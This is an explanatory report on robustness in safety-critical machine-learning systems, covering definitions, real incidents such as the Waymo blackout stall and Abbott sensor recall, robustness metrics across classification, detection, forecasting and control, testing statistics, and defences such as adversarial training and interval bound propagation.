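# Generic and problem-specific approaches to robustness in safety-critical systems

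## What does robustness mean, and what makes an approach generic or specific?

A system is robust when it keeps performing acceptably as its inputs or surroundings change. Robustness matters most in safety-critical systems, such as driverless cars and insulin pumps, whose failure can injure people or destroy equipment. Many of these systems now contain machine-learning models, programs that learn their behaviour from example data instead of following hand-written rules, and these models often pass their tests and then fail in use. Engineers try to prevent this with generic techniques, which work in much the same form on almost any model, and problem-specific ones, which start from knowledge of one task, such as how insulin acts or how a water tank fills. Which kind suits a system depends on what "robust" has to mean for that system, which varies considerably.

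In December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they went through more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. Occasionally, a car requests a confirmation check before it crosses. That day, so many requests arrived together that a backlog delayed the answers. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune. Robustness here would have meant that the whole fleet kept moving when a large part of the city changed at once.

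Medicine can pose nearly the opposite problem, a fault inside one small device. Abbott (2025), which makes glucose sensors for people with diabetes, announced that a manufacturing issue could make some of them give readings below the true level. A wearer who trusts a falsely low reading may eat sugar they do not need or skip insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration's recall notice, *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths that Abbott had reported in connection with the fault by 7 January 2026. A robust treatment system would keep its dosing decisions safe even if a sensor gave plausible but wrong readings for a long time.

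Most changes in a chemical plant are expected. The automation company Yokogawa (2023) reports that its learned controller ran a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant for almost a year with a high level of performance. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, identifies changes in temperature, feed composition and heat as disturbances that can affect product quality and energy use. A robust controller keeps both steady despite these disturbances. Almost a year of operation is decent evidence that Yokogawa's controller can do this, although a field test includes only the disturbances that happen to arise.

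### Four choices behind a robustness claim

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition that fits all of these cases. It leaves four things to choose. The *target* is whatever must stay stable, for example a model's accuracy. The *modifier* is whatever changes, for example the lighting in the images. The *domain* is the range of changes that count, and it depends on the setting: a warehouse robot needs no allowance for snow. The *tolerance* is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, when

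d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures how far the target has moved, and do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m rather than just observing that value. Because of the words "for every", a single bad case inside the domain breaks the claim, however rare it is. An estimate of the model's uncertainty would weight the same case by its probability, so a rare case might barely affect it.

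In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reduce the scheme to two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and use them to argue for sector-specific standards under the European Union's AI Act. The first question requires a choice, because performance has several measures that trade off against each other. A video filter for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks many acceptable videos. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept false alarms. Someone has to decide which kind of error must not increase before anyone can test for it.

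One of their examples is a classifier that detects renal cell carcinoma, a kidney cancer, in images of stained tissue. Its developers trained it on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection, and tested it on slides from the University of Aachen. A complete claim for such a classifier might read as follows, with limits invented for illustration:

> On tissue slides from Aachen, the classifier's AUROC falls by at most 0.03 when an attacker who knows the whole model changes each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255.

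AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random slide with a tumour than to a random slide without one. A perfect classifier reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

The target could instead be the classification of each slide. An attack can change these classifications without changing AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a classifier with a fixed cut-off starts to miss tumours.

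Changing the modifier from an attacker to a new hospital requires a different experiment. Tamponi and colleagues discuss the kidney study alongside one on tuberculosis, in which researchers trained a classifier on chest X-rays from Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American ones. Both studies compared AUROC before and after the change, but the tuberculosis study needed a second dataset instead of the kidney study's six attack methods at three strengths each.

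The other two choices, the domain and the tolerance, matter as much. A classifier that passed may fail if the domain widens from 2 brightness levels to 8. If the domain also includes slides from a second laboratory that stains them differently, the Aachen result is no longer enough to determine whether the classifier is robust. Tightening the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.003 leaves the attack unchanged, but fewer classifiers pass, and the tester needs many more slides to measure such a small drop.

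The claim also requires adequate baseline performance. A classifier whose AUROC drops from 0.60 to 0.58 satisfies the claim but is useless, and researchers disagree about whether to call it robust. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) treats robustness as separate from accuracy, so a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is maximally robust. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* likewise argues that the usual practice of measuring robustness through task accuracy has no theoretical justification. Freiesleben and Grote, by contrast, see little point in analyzing robustness unless the model performs well under ordinary conditions.

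A short result from Tibo and colleagues makes this disagreement much less important. Suppose a classifier is right on a share α of unaltered inputs, and a perturbation changes the true answer for at most a share ε of inputs and the classifier's answer with probability δ. Then the classifier's accuracy on perturbed inputs is at least α − ε − δ. With 95% accuracy, 1% changed truths and 3% changed answers, at least 91% remains. Stability and accuracy are separate properties, but a safety engineer needs both, and "performing acceptably" covers both.

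### Why nothing is robust to everything

A robustness claim needs a specified domain. Tamponi and colleagues report that Europe's adopted technical document on neural-network robustness describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No useful model meets that description if it is taken literally. Freiesleben and Grote write that universal domains "generally make little sense", since for any model there is some kind of data on which its performance drops. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) tries to prove a similar point, that a guarantee fails if one allowed change harms some of the tasks. The proof as written works only for guarantees that permit no exceptions, since a guarantee that allows failure on 5% of tasks still holds after a change that harms 1% of them. The paper's corollary, that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies both the tasks and the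 changes, is still sound.

Even a modest robustness guarantee can be too strong. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a model that reads handwritten digits. The guarantee is that whenever the model reads an image as a 2, it also reads every realistic image within some small fixed distance as a 2. Suppose a series of realistic images, each within that distance of the one before, leads from an image the model reads as a 2 to one it reads as a 3. The guarantee then requires the model to read every image in the series as a 2, including the last, which is a contradiction. The guarantee can therefore hold only if the model answers "2" always or never. This argument assumes that such a series exists, but Hornischer's main theorem drops the assumption and relies on other principles about trustworthy behaviour.

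For the kidney classifier, this means the answer has to change somewhere between healthy and cancerous tissue, and slides close to that border cannot have the same safety margin as slides far from it. Hornischer considers letting the margin vary from input to input, which guarantees too little, and finds probabilistic guarantees more promising.

### Attacks, accidents and feedback

Much of the literature sorts changes by whether someone intends them. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that classified images of skin moles as malignant tumours with high confidence after the images were altered with noise that no person would notice. Whether a change is slight depends on the measure, and Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) describe three common ones in *A.I. Robustness*.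 L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the straight-line distance between two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A small sticker on a stop sign, which can lead a model to classify the sign as a speed-limit sign, is small by L0 and large by L∞, whereas faint noise across the whole image is large by L0 and small by L∞.

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can change. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change the sign but not the car's software. They may want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Keeping a model secret helps less than one might hope, because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

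*Natural corruptions* occur without an attacker, as when dim light adds grain to a photograph. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Corruptions can cause a shift, but one can also occur when every input is flawless. In 2020, a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19. By the end of 2022, new variants caused these symptoms less often, so a model that had learned to rely on them would be using outdated signs, even with perfect records of every patient.

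Robustness results also differ in how much of the machine they cover. At *component level* they concern one model's output, and at *system level* they concern what the whole vehicle, device or plant does. Results at the two levels can differ greatly, as in the San Francisco outage, when a fleet stalled despite thousands of successful crossings. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats every car as independent.

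Many safety-critical systems also run in a *closed loop*, where the system's actions change the inputs it receives next. When a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, a push that is slightly too hard leaves the pole at a worse angle for the next push, whereas a tumour classifier's error on one slide does not affect the next slide. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines controllers that learn by trial and error in a mathematical model of such a cart. A controller trained in an accurate model withstood disturbances and small mismatches between the model and the physical cart, but one trained in a poor model did well in simulation and failed on the hardware.

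### From generic to tailored methods

A *generic method* is one that engineers apply in much the same form to many tasks, with little knowledge of any one of them. A *tailored method* draws on knowledge of one problem class or deployment, such as its physics, sensors, and likely failures. Most real techniques fall somewhere between these two extremes.

Adversarial training is near the generic end. It trains a model on inputs altered, within a set limit, to raise its error as much as possible, and it requires little about the task beyond that limit and a way to compute the alterations. Domain randomisation is more specific. Engineers train a controller in simulation while varying physical quantities at random. The method is general, but someone has to choose the quantities and their ranges. A runtime guard, which checks a controller's proposed actions and overrides unsafe ones, is more specific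 still when its thresholds come from the equations of the machine it protects. Waymo's response to the outage, an update that gives its cars information about regional power failures, is at the specific end and could not be applied to a task such as analysing kidney slides.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) tests the two middle techniques on standard control problems, including the cart and pole. When the true mass was 30% below the assumed one, a learned controller with a guard stayed stable, but on the cart it had to act more often, and the guard intervened about 14% of the time. Randomising the mass by up to 40% during training removed this sensitivity with negligible drawbacks. But the training range included the tested mass, so the result does not show how the controller would handle a change left out of training, such as a sticky wheel.

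Research surveys tend to favour generic approaches. Tocchetti and colleagues group part of the literature by technique ("robustness by") and part by architecture or task ("robustness for"), which is close to the distinction between generic and specific approaches. But they excluded papers that required domain-specific expertise, giving healthcare as an example. Such a survey therefore covers few of the methods that an insulin pump maker would consider first.

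The argument for generic methods is that they can be reused and may protect against hazards that designers did not anticipate. A team can use one technique, with its software and benchmarks, for both cars and X-rays, and a small manufacturer may have no specialist who could build anything better. Tailored methods protect only against the hazards their designers thought of, and designers can miss or underestimate hazards. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from the company Zoox drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes this as the only event of its kind that Zoox had experienced. Zoox updated its vehicles' software to detect smoke better. The software already had some ability to detect smoke, so the designers had foreseen the hazard but underestimated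 it.

A generic method might not have done better, because a technique that works on every model need not protect against every change. People who argue for generic methods can wrongly infer that it does. Freiesleben and Grote note that the common defences against adversarial examples tend to work only for certain attacks. They also argue that predicting well outside the range of the training data requires building knowledge of the underlying process into the learning, which supports tailoring the method to the problem.

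Supporters of tailored methods add that effort is limited and should go to the failures that matter in a given application. Defences against attackers, for example, may be vital for a self-driving car but worthless to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. But the knowledge behind a tailored method can be wrong. In *Learning When to Act*, a classical controller that relied on predictions based on an assumed mass failed on both the pendulum and the cart when the true mass was 30% lower, because the systems moved faster than its equations predicted.

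## How is robustness measured for different kinds of problem?

To compare a generic method with a tailored one, an engineer needs a measure of robustness that suits the task. Researchers use different measures for different problem classes because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, a forecast is wrong by some amount, and a controller's actions have effects that build up over time. The simplest measures require almost no knowledge of the task, but they don't account for how much harm an error would do.

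### Classification

The usual measure for classification is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under the worst perturbation found within a stated limit. For a model f and n test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, the ideal value is

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of inputs for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size in a norm such as L∞, and ε is the limit on that size. When ε is zero, the formula gives *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right.

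Nobody can try every δ, so testers run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a harmful δ. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. It works out whether increasing or decreasing each input value would raise the model's error, then changes every value by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the result back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

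A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. If an attack finds an error, the model fails on that input, but if it finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed. Suppose harmful changes exist for 60 of 100 images and a weak attack finds only half of them. The tester then reports a robust accuracy of 70% when the true value is 40%. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated set changes the output in a forbidden way. The certified share of images can understate robustness, because a proof may fail for an image on which the model is safe.

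For natural corruptions such as fog and blur, testers usually average the results instead of searching for the worst case. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe two measures. The robustness score is accuracy on corrupted data divided by accuracy on clean data. The mean corruption error compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older image classifier, across many corruptions and severities.

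The robustness score can be higher for a less accurate model. A model that falls from 60% to 57% scores 0.95, while one that falls from 95% to 85.5% scores only 0.90, although the second is far more accurate in both conditions. *Effective robustness* avoids this problem. It is a model's accuracy on the changed data minus the accuracy expected of models with the same clean accuracy.

Any average over perturbations can hide the worst case. Suppose a tester applies ten corruptions to 100 images, and each corruption makes the model misclassify a different ten images. The average accuracy is 90%, but each image is misclassified under one of the corruptions, so the robust accuracy over the ten corruptions is zero. If the model misclassified the same ten images every time, the average accuracy and the robust accuracy would both be 90%.

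An average can also hide one especially harmful corruption. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranks 11 models that plan a car's path from camera images, first on clean data and then under nine corruptions. Compared with the clean ranking, 6 of the 55 pairs of models change order when results are averaged over the corruptions, and 17 change order under snow alone. One model rises from seventh place to second in snow, and another drops from sixth to last. A company operating in a snowy city could easily choose the wrong model if it relied on the average.

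### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds, so it can miss an object, report one that is not there, or put a box in the wrong place. Testers count a box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. They measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a benchmark that requires an overlap of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. Two ratios follow from the counts:

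precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of missed objects. A detector that reports only what it is sure of has high precision and low recall. *Average precision* summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and *mean average precision* (mAP) averages it over types of object.

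To measure an object detector's robustness, testers corrupt the test images and calculate its mean average precision (mAP) again. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the mAP of four recent detectors fell steadily as corruption became more severe. A detector's mAP "in fog" therefore means little unless the tester also reports how thick the fog was.

A combined score can also make different kinds of failure hard to tell apart. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, separates finding a person from locating them precisely. It compares location accuracy across conditions using only the people the detector finds in all of them. Without this rule, haze that hid all the small, distant people might appear to improve location accuracy, because only the easy cases would remain.

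An average improvement can also hide losses in individual cases. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a method for improving detectors that use laser scans. Across 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object type, average precision under corruption rose by a mean of 4 points. But for one pedestrian detector it fell from 4.19 to 3.87 out of 100. The drop is small, but both scores are so low that the detector barely works for pedestrians.

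The main thing mAP leaves out is the consequences of each error. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. Similarly, *EPSM* (2025) notes that a vehicle must detect a pedestrian crossing in front of it but can safely ignore a car 50 m behind it that is driving the other way.

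Kaul and colleagues convert each error into the braking it could require. If a car closes on an object at speed Δv from a distance R, and needs a time t to react, the necessary deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t)),

assuming that the object keeps a steady speed. With Δv = 15 m/s and t = 0.3 s, a stationary object 40 m ahead requires about 3.2 m/s². At 20 m, it requires about 7.3 m/s², which is an emergency stop. For a missed object, they take the highest value during the miss. For a phantom object, they multiply the average value by the duration, which estimates how much speed the car would lose for nothing.

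One phantom in Kaul and colleagues' data lasted 19 seconds. It would not have required hard braking at any point, but it would have slowed a car travelling at about 8 m/s by an estimated 7.2 m/s. In another case, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, with a peak braking demand of 2.4 m/s². Across two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. Most errors that lower mAP may therefore matter little for safety, though the share depends on those thresholds. The method also cannot replace a closed-loop test, because it estimates how a car would have to react but does not let the car react.

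### Isolated and consecutive errors

Frame-by-frame scores also leave out the timing of errors. Suppose two classifiers each check 1,000 camera frames for an obstacle, at 10 frames a second. Each errs on 50 frames, so both have an accuracy of 95%. The first errs only in isolated frames, so each error lasts a tenth of a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m. The second makes all its errors in a row, over five seconds, during which the car travels 75 m.

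Driving systems can usually tolerate the first pattern, because a tracker retains an object briefly after the detector loses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system whose tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed frames in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash. With these limits, the first classifier would never come close to a crash, but the second would reach the 14-frame limit after 1.4 seconds, with 3.6 seconds of errors remaining.

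Such a run can happen despite the 95% figure because the glare or odd angle that causes one miss is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row starting at any given frame would be 0.05¹⁴, or less than one in a quintillion.

Piazzoni and colleagues argue that in fast-changing traffic, losing an object for a long stretch may matter more than the average error over the same period. To study such gaps, they connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and replaced Apollo's perception with a model that switched at random between detecting and missing other vehicles. They could then vary the length of each gap separately from the share of time a vehicle was detected. Engineers can use a similar set-up to measure how long a gap a particular driving system tolerates.

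Engineers who want to use component tests in a safety argument must therefore relate errors in single frames to errors across sequences of frames. *The missing link* (2021) does this by listing the patterns of errors that could cause a hazard and bounding the probability of each pattern under particular conditions. For instance, if a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, the car may misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it.

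Even the number of misses depends on the tester's choices. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) notes that a tester might reasonably ignore one missed frame in the middle of a track if the miss cannot affect the driving. Some testers also match each detection to the moment the sensor recorded the data. This leaves out computing time, so a slow detector can look as good as a fast one.

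### Forecasting

A forecast is almost never exactly right, so testers measure the size of its error. For n forecasts ŷᵢ of true values yᵢ, the mean absolute error is (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|. Testers measure robustness by how much this error grows when the inputs change.

Equal errors can have very different consequences. If a glucose forecast is 90 mg/dL and the true value turns out to be 60, the forecast has hidden a dangerous low. A forecast of 210 for a true value of 180 is wrong by the same amount but is much less likely to lead to serious harm. A weighted error takes this into account:

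weighted error = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) × |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|,

where the weight w is large for dangerous mistakes. Someone with clinical knowledge has to set the weights. Even a team that uses a purely generic defence may thus need a tailored measure to tell whether it helped.

When predicting a vehicle's path, researchers often report the *average displacement error*, the mean distance between the predicted and true positions, and the *final displacement error*, the distance at the last predicted step. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses both to compare three models on live data from a test car at three junctions. The models predicted the car's own path but did not steer it. On clean data, all three had errors below 0.1 m.

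In their results, the single-step attack produced final errors of 1.9 to 3.0 m, while a ten-step attack with the same limit on the perturbation produced errors of 5.3 to 8.0 m. A tester who used only the single-step attack would have understated the worst error found by a factor of roughly three to four. Many of the wrong paths were also smooth enough for a real car to drive, so a check for physically impossible motion might not catch them.

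Averaging over the junctions would also hide how the models differ at each one. Under the stronger attack, the simplest model had a mean final error of 6.4 m and a larger transformer model had 6.3 m. But at the second junction the simplest model's error was 8.0 m and the transformer's was 5.4 m, while the transformer had the larger error at the other two junctions.

The experiment also shows a weakness of norm limits. The attack could change every input by up to 0.05, whatever the input's unit. In standard units, a change of 0.05 m/s in speed is trivial, but a change of 0.05 in lane curvature turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. A single ε is easy to apply to any model, but one chosen without knowledge of the inputs may not describe a realistic hazard.

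### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector watches for rare events, such as a failing pump or an imminent collision. Its three main measures are recall, the false alarm rate and the delay:

false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN) and delay = time of alarm − time when the event began,

where TN is the number of normal cases in which the detector correctly stays silent.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) illustrates the trade-offs with an emergency-braking monitor. In trials where the vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, a recall of 99.95%. All the misses occurred during slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, so a test at higher speeds would not have revealed them. The monitor also braked in 4 of the 18 trials that required no braking. With so few trials, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be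 between about 6% and 48%.

When something crossed the vehicle's path instead, the false alarm rate was only 1.1%, but recall fell to 76%. The monitor often waits for several urgent scans in a row before it brakes, which prevents false alarms but delays braking. If each scan has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, requiring three in a row reduces the chance to one in a million. At ten scans a second, the two extra scans take 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 3 m.

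A low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. A detector that checks a plant once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so a rate of 0.1% gives about 86 false alarms. If a real fault occurs once a month, operators may soon learn to ignore the alarm. AUROC largely hides this problem because it does not depend on how common faults are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that AUROC can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other, and recommend adding precision-recall curves.

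### Control

A controller's errors change its later inputs, so counting wrong outputs is not enough. Engineers usually ask three things about a controller:

- Is it stable, meaning that the system stays near its target, or returns to it, after a limited disturbance?
- Does it violate any constraints, such as a maximum water level or a minimum distance to another car?
- What is its worst-case cost over the disturbances that it should withstand?

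The cost adds up penalties over time, for example for distance from the target and for energy used. If c(xₜ, uₜ) is the penalty for being in state xₜ and taking action uₜ, and W is the set of disturbances, then

worst-case cost = the maximum over w in W of Σₜ c(xₜ, uₜ).

Each measure misses something that the others can detect. A controller with a comfortable stability margin may still let a tank overflow before the level settles. Counting constraint violations would reveal the overflow but might not show how large it was. The worst-case cost can include the size of the violation, but it depends on the choice of W and on how well the tester searches it. A search that misses the worst disturbance makes the controller look more robust than it is, just as a weak attack does for a classifier.

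Closed-loop tests can also reveal dangers that accident counts miss. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines what happens when the vehicle ahead briefly disappears from a car's perception. On highways, disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. Stop-and-go traffic produced fewer collisions, but the gap between vehicles shrank to less than 1 m in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% in normal conditions.

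At 10 frames a second, 0.4 seconds is only four frames, far fewer than the 14 in the earlier example. The number of misses a car can tolerate depends on its speed, its distance from the obstacle and its controller. Conversely, a sticker that fools a stop-sign detector in a few frames may not make the car run the sign.

### How much testing a claim needs

All these measures come from a limited number of tests. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in n tests therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the team needs about 47,000 tests in total, with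 no other failures.

A camera at 10 frames a second records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but if the car meets one new situation a minute, the recording contains only about 50 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6%, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent tests would give. At the same pace, the car would need 500 hours to meet 30,000 separate situations.

Longer recordings do not always solve this problem. Salako and Muhammad note that driving data can cluster by route and weather. They considered a cautious assessor who had some doubt that the tests were independent, and calculated how confident that assessor could be, after a run without failures, that a classifier's failure rate was below 1 in 100. As the run grew longer, this confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero. An unreliable system can go a long time without failing if conditions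 stay easy, so a very long perfect run may be due more to those conditions than to the system's quality. The calculation uses the worst case consistent with the assessor's evidence, so a less cautious assessor could be more confident.

The type of failure also matters. In another calculation, Salako and Muhammad considered a classifier that made its first error after about 900 billion correct answers. When they treated misses and false alarms as separate risks, restoring 95% confidence required about ten trillion further correct answers, roughly a thousand times as many as when they combined the two. A log that doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms can therefore make a system look safer than the evidence justifies.

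The 3/n rule also assumes that future conditions resemble the tests and that the system stays the same. A major software update can change the failure rate, so earlier evidence may no longer apply. Conditions stop resembling the tests when an attacker chooses the inputs on which the system is most likely to fail, so thirty thousand ordinary drives provide almost no evidence about how the system performs under attack.

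### The 2023 framework and its successors

Direct testing quickly becomes impractical as limits on the failure rate get stricter. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests, which may have to be repeated after every software change. A 2023 survey of safety-critical computer vision, later the first paper in Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), proposed a shortcut.

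Under the framework, testers first measure a model's failure rate on ordinary images and under several attacks. They then repeat this with different settings for the attacks and defences to get a range of results. Finally, they reject any model that does not consistently stay within limits that the survey takes from industrial standards. These limits are 10⁻⁹ failures per second where lives are at risk and 10⁻⁶ where any harm is possible. The survey used only 100 images per attack, in the hope that, because attacks look for the worst case, a small number of attacked images could replace an enormous ordinary test. Every model and defence tested failed by a wide margin, and no defence helped against all the attacks.

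The attacks exposed serious weaknesses, but the comparison with the standards is doubtful. The survey defines the failure rate as the number of misclassified images divided by processing time, so a computer that is ten times faster has ten times the failure rate even if it gives the same answers. A slow defence looks safer for the same reason, and the survey found that slower processing explained most of the apparent improvement from defences.

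The limits may not apply to this kind of error. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), developers who follow the car safety standard ISO 26262 control software faults through qualitative measures, such as prescribed development practices, and use numerical failure rates for random hardware faults, such as a broken chip. A small-perturbation attack also doesn't give an upper limit on failures in use, because heavy fog can change an image far more than the attack is allowed to.

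Meyers's later work shifted from industrial limits to the cost of an attack. *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) estimates S(t), the probability that a model withstands an attack for at least time t. It considers a model broken if training it costs more than finding an input that defeats it. Deeper networks lasted slightly longer in the tests, but mainly because they took longer to run. A follow-up, *Survival of the Cheapest* (2024), applies similar reasoning to the choice of hardware.

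This approach can help a team discard a weak model before running expensive tests. It is much less useful for predicting accidents, because a model that is hard to attack may still fail in snow. The work on operating data and braking demand addresses accidents more directly, but it requires detailed logs and knowledge of how the vehicle moves, which a generic benchmark does not provide.

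## How do generic techniques work, and what do they cost?

Some generic defences come with a proof that covers only small changes, while others make errors less likely without any proof.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the average error on the training data is small. Adversarial training does the same with inputs that an attack has already altered. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

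min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ is the set of weights, x an input, y its true label, and E an average over the data. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of allowed perturbations δ, such as all changes of at most 8/255 to each colour value in an image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender chooses θ to minimise the average loss (the outer minimum) when an attacker chooses the worst δ for each input (the inner maximum).

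Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with the projected gradient descent that testers also use:

1. Take some training examples and give each a small random perturbation within the limit.
2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value, and move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
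3. Bring any value that has moved too far back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often ten times in all.
4. Calculate how the loss on the altered examples would respond to a small change in each weight, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Steps 2 and 3 are δ ← proj_S(δ + α × sign(∇_δ L)), and step 4 is θ ← θ − η∇_θ L, where η is the learning rate. The attack then restarts on the new weights.

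A linear classifier with three inputs shows why this works. Suppose its weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and it answers "yes" when the weighted sum of the inputs is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.5, 1.0), the score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the answer is "yes". An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.3 lowers the first and third and raises the second, because the second has a negative weight. The score falls by 0.3 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.05 to −0.05, and the answer changes to "no".

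Suppose the correct answer was "yes" and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), a common choice. One weight update on the altered input, (0.2, 0.8, 0.7), at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to about (2.01, −0.96, 0.54). The score on the original input rises to 1.06. The worst score within the limit rises from −0.05 to about 0.01, so the classifier now gets this example right for any alteration within the limit.

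Tiny changes can defeat an image classifier because their effects add up across many inputs. An attacker can lower a linear score by the largest change allowed to each input times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each has a weight of 0.01, lowering every value by 8/255 lowers the score by about 0.96.

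It also shows how a classifier can lose accuracy. If the second and third weights were zero, the original score would still be 1.0, but the attacker could lower it by only 0.6. The classifier would be safer on this example but would no longer use two of its three inputs. If those inputs help with other examples, clean accuracy falls.

For a linear model, one step in the right direction finds the worst perturbation. In a neural network, the best direction changes as the input moves, so the attack has to recalculate it after every step and may still miss the worst case. Adversarial training therefore does not guarantee robustness, even on the training examples. It makes a successful attack within the chosen limit less likely, and testers have to measure by how much.

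### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces the search for a bad perturbation with a calculation that covers all of them. It starts with a range for each input value and works out a range for each value in the next layer of the network, and so on up to the output. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and offsets b have midpoints c and half-widths r, then

new midpoints = Wc + b and new half-widths = |W|r,

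where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, and the method does the same to both ends of each range. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no perturbation within the limit can change the answer.

For the three-input classifier, the method gives the exact range of scores, from −0.05 to 2.05. With more layers, the ranges become too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input between 0.2 and 0.8, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Over many layers, such errors can make the final range useless.

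Certified training deals with this by calculating the loss from the worst end of the ranges, so the weights settle on values that keep the ranges narrow. This gives a guarantee for every perturbation within the limit. But keeping the ranges narrow restricts the network, which may then be unable to represent distinctions the task needs.

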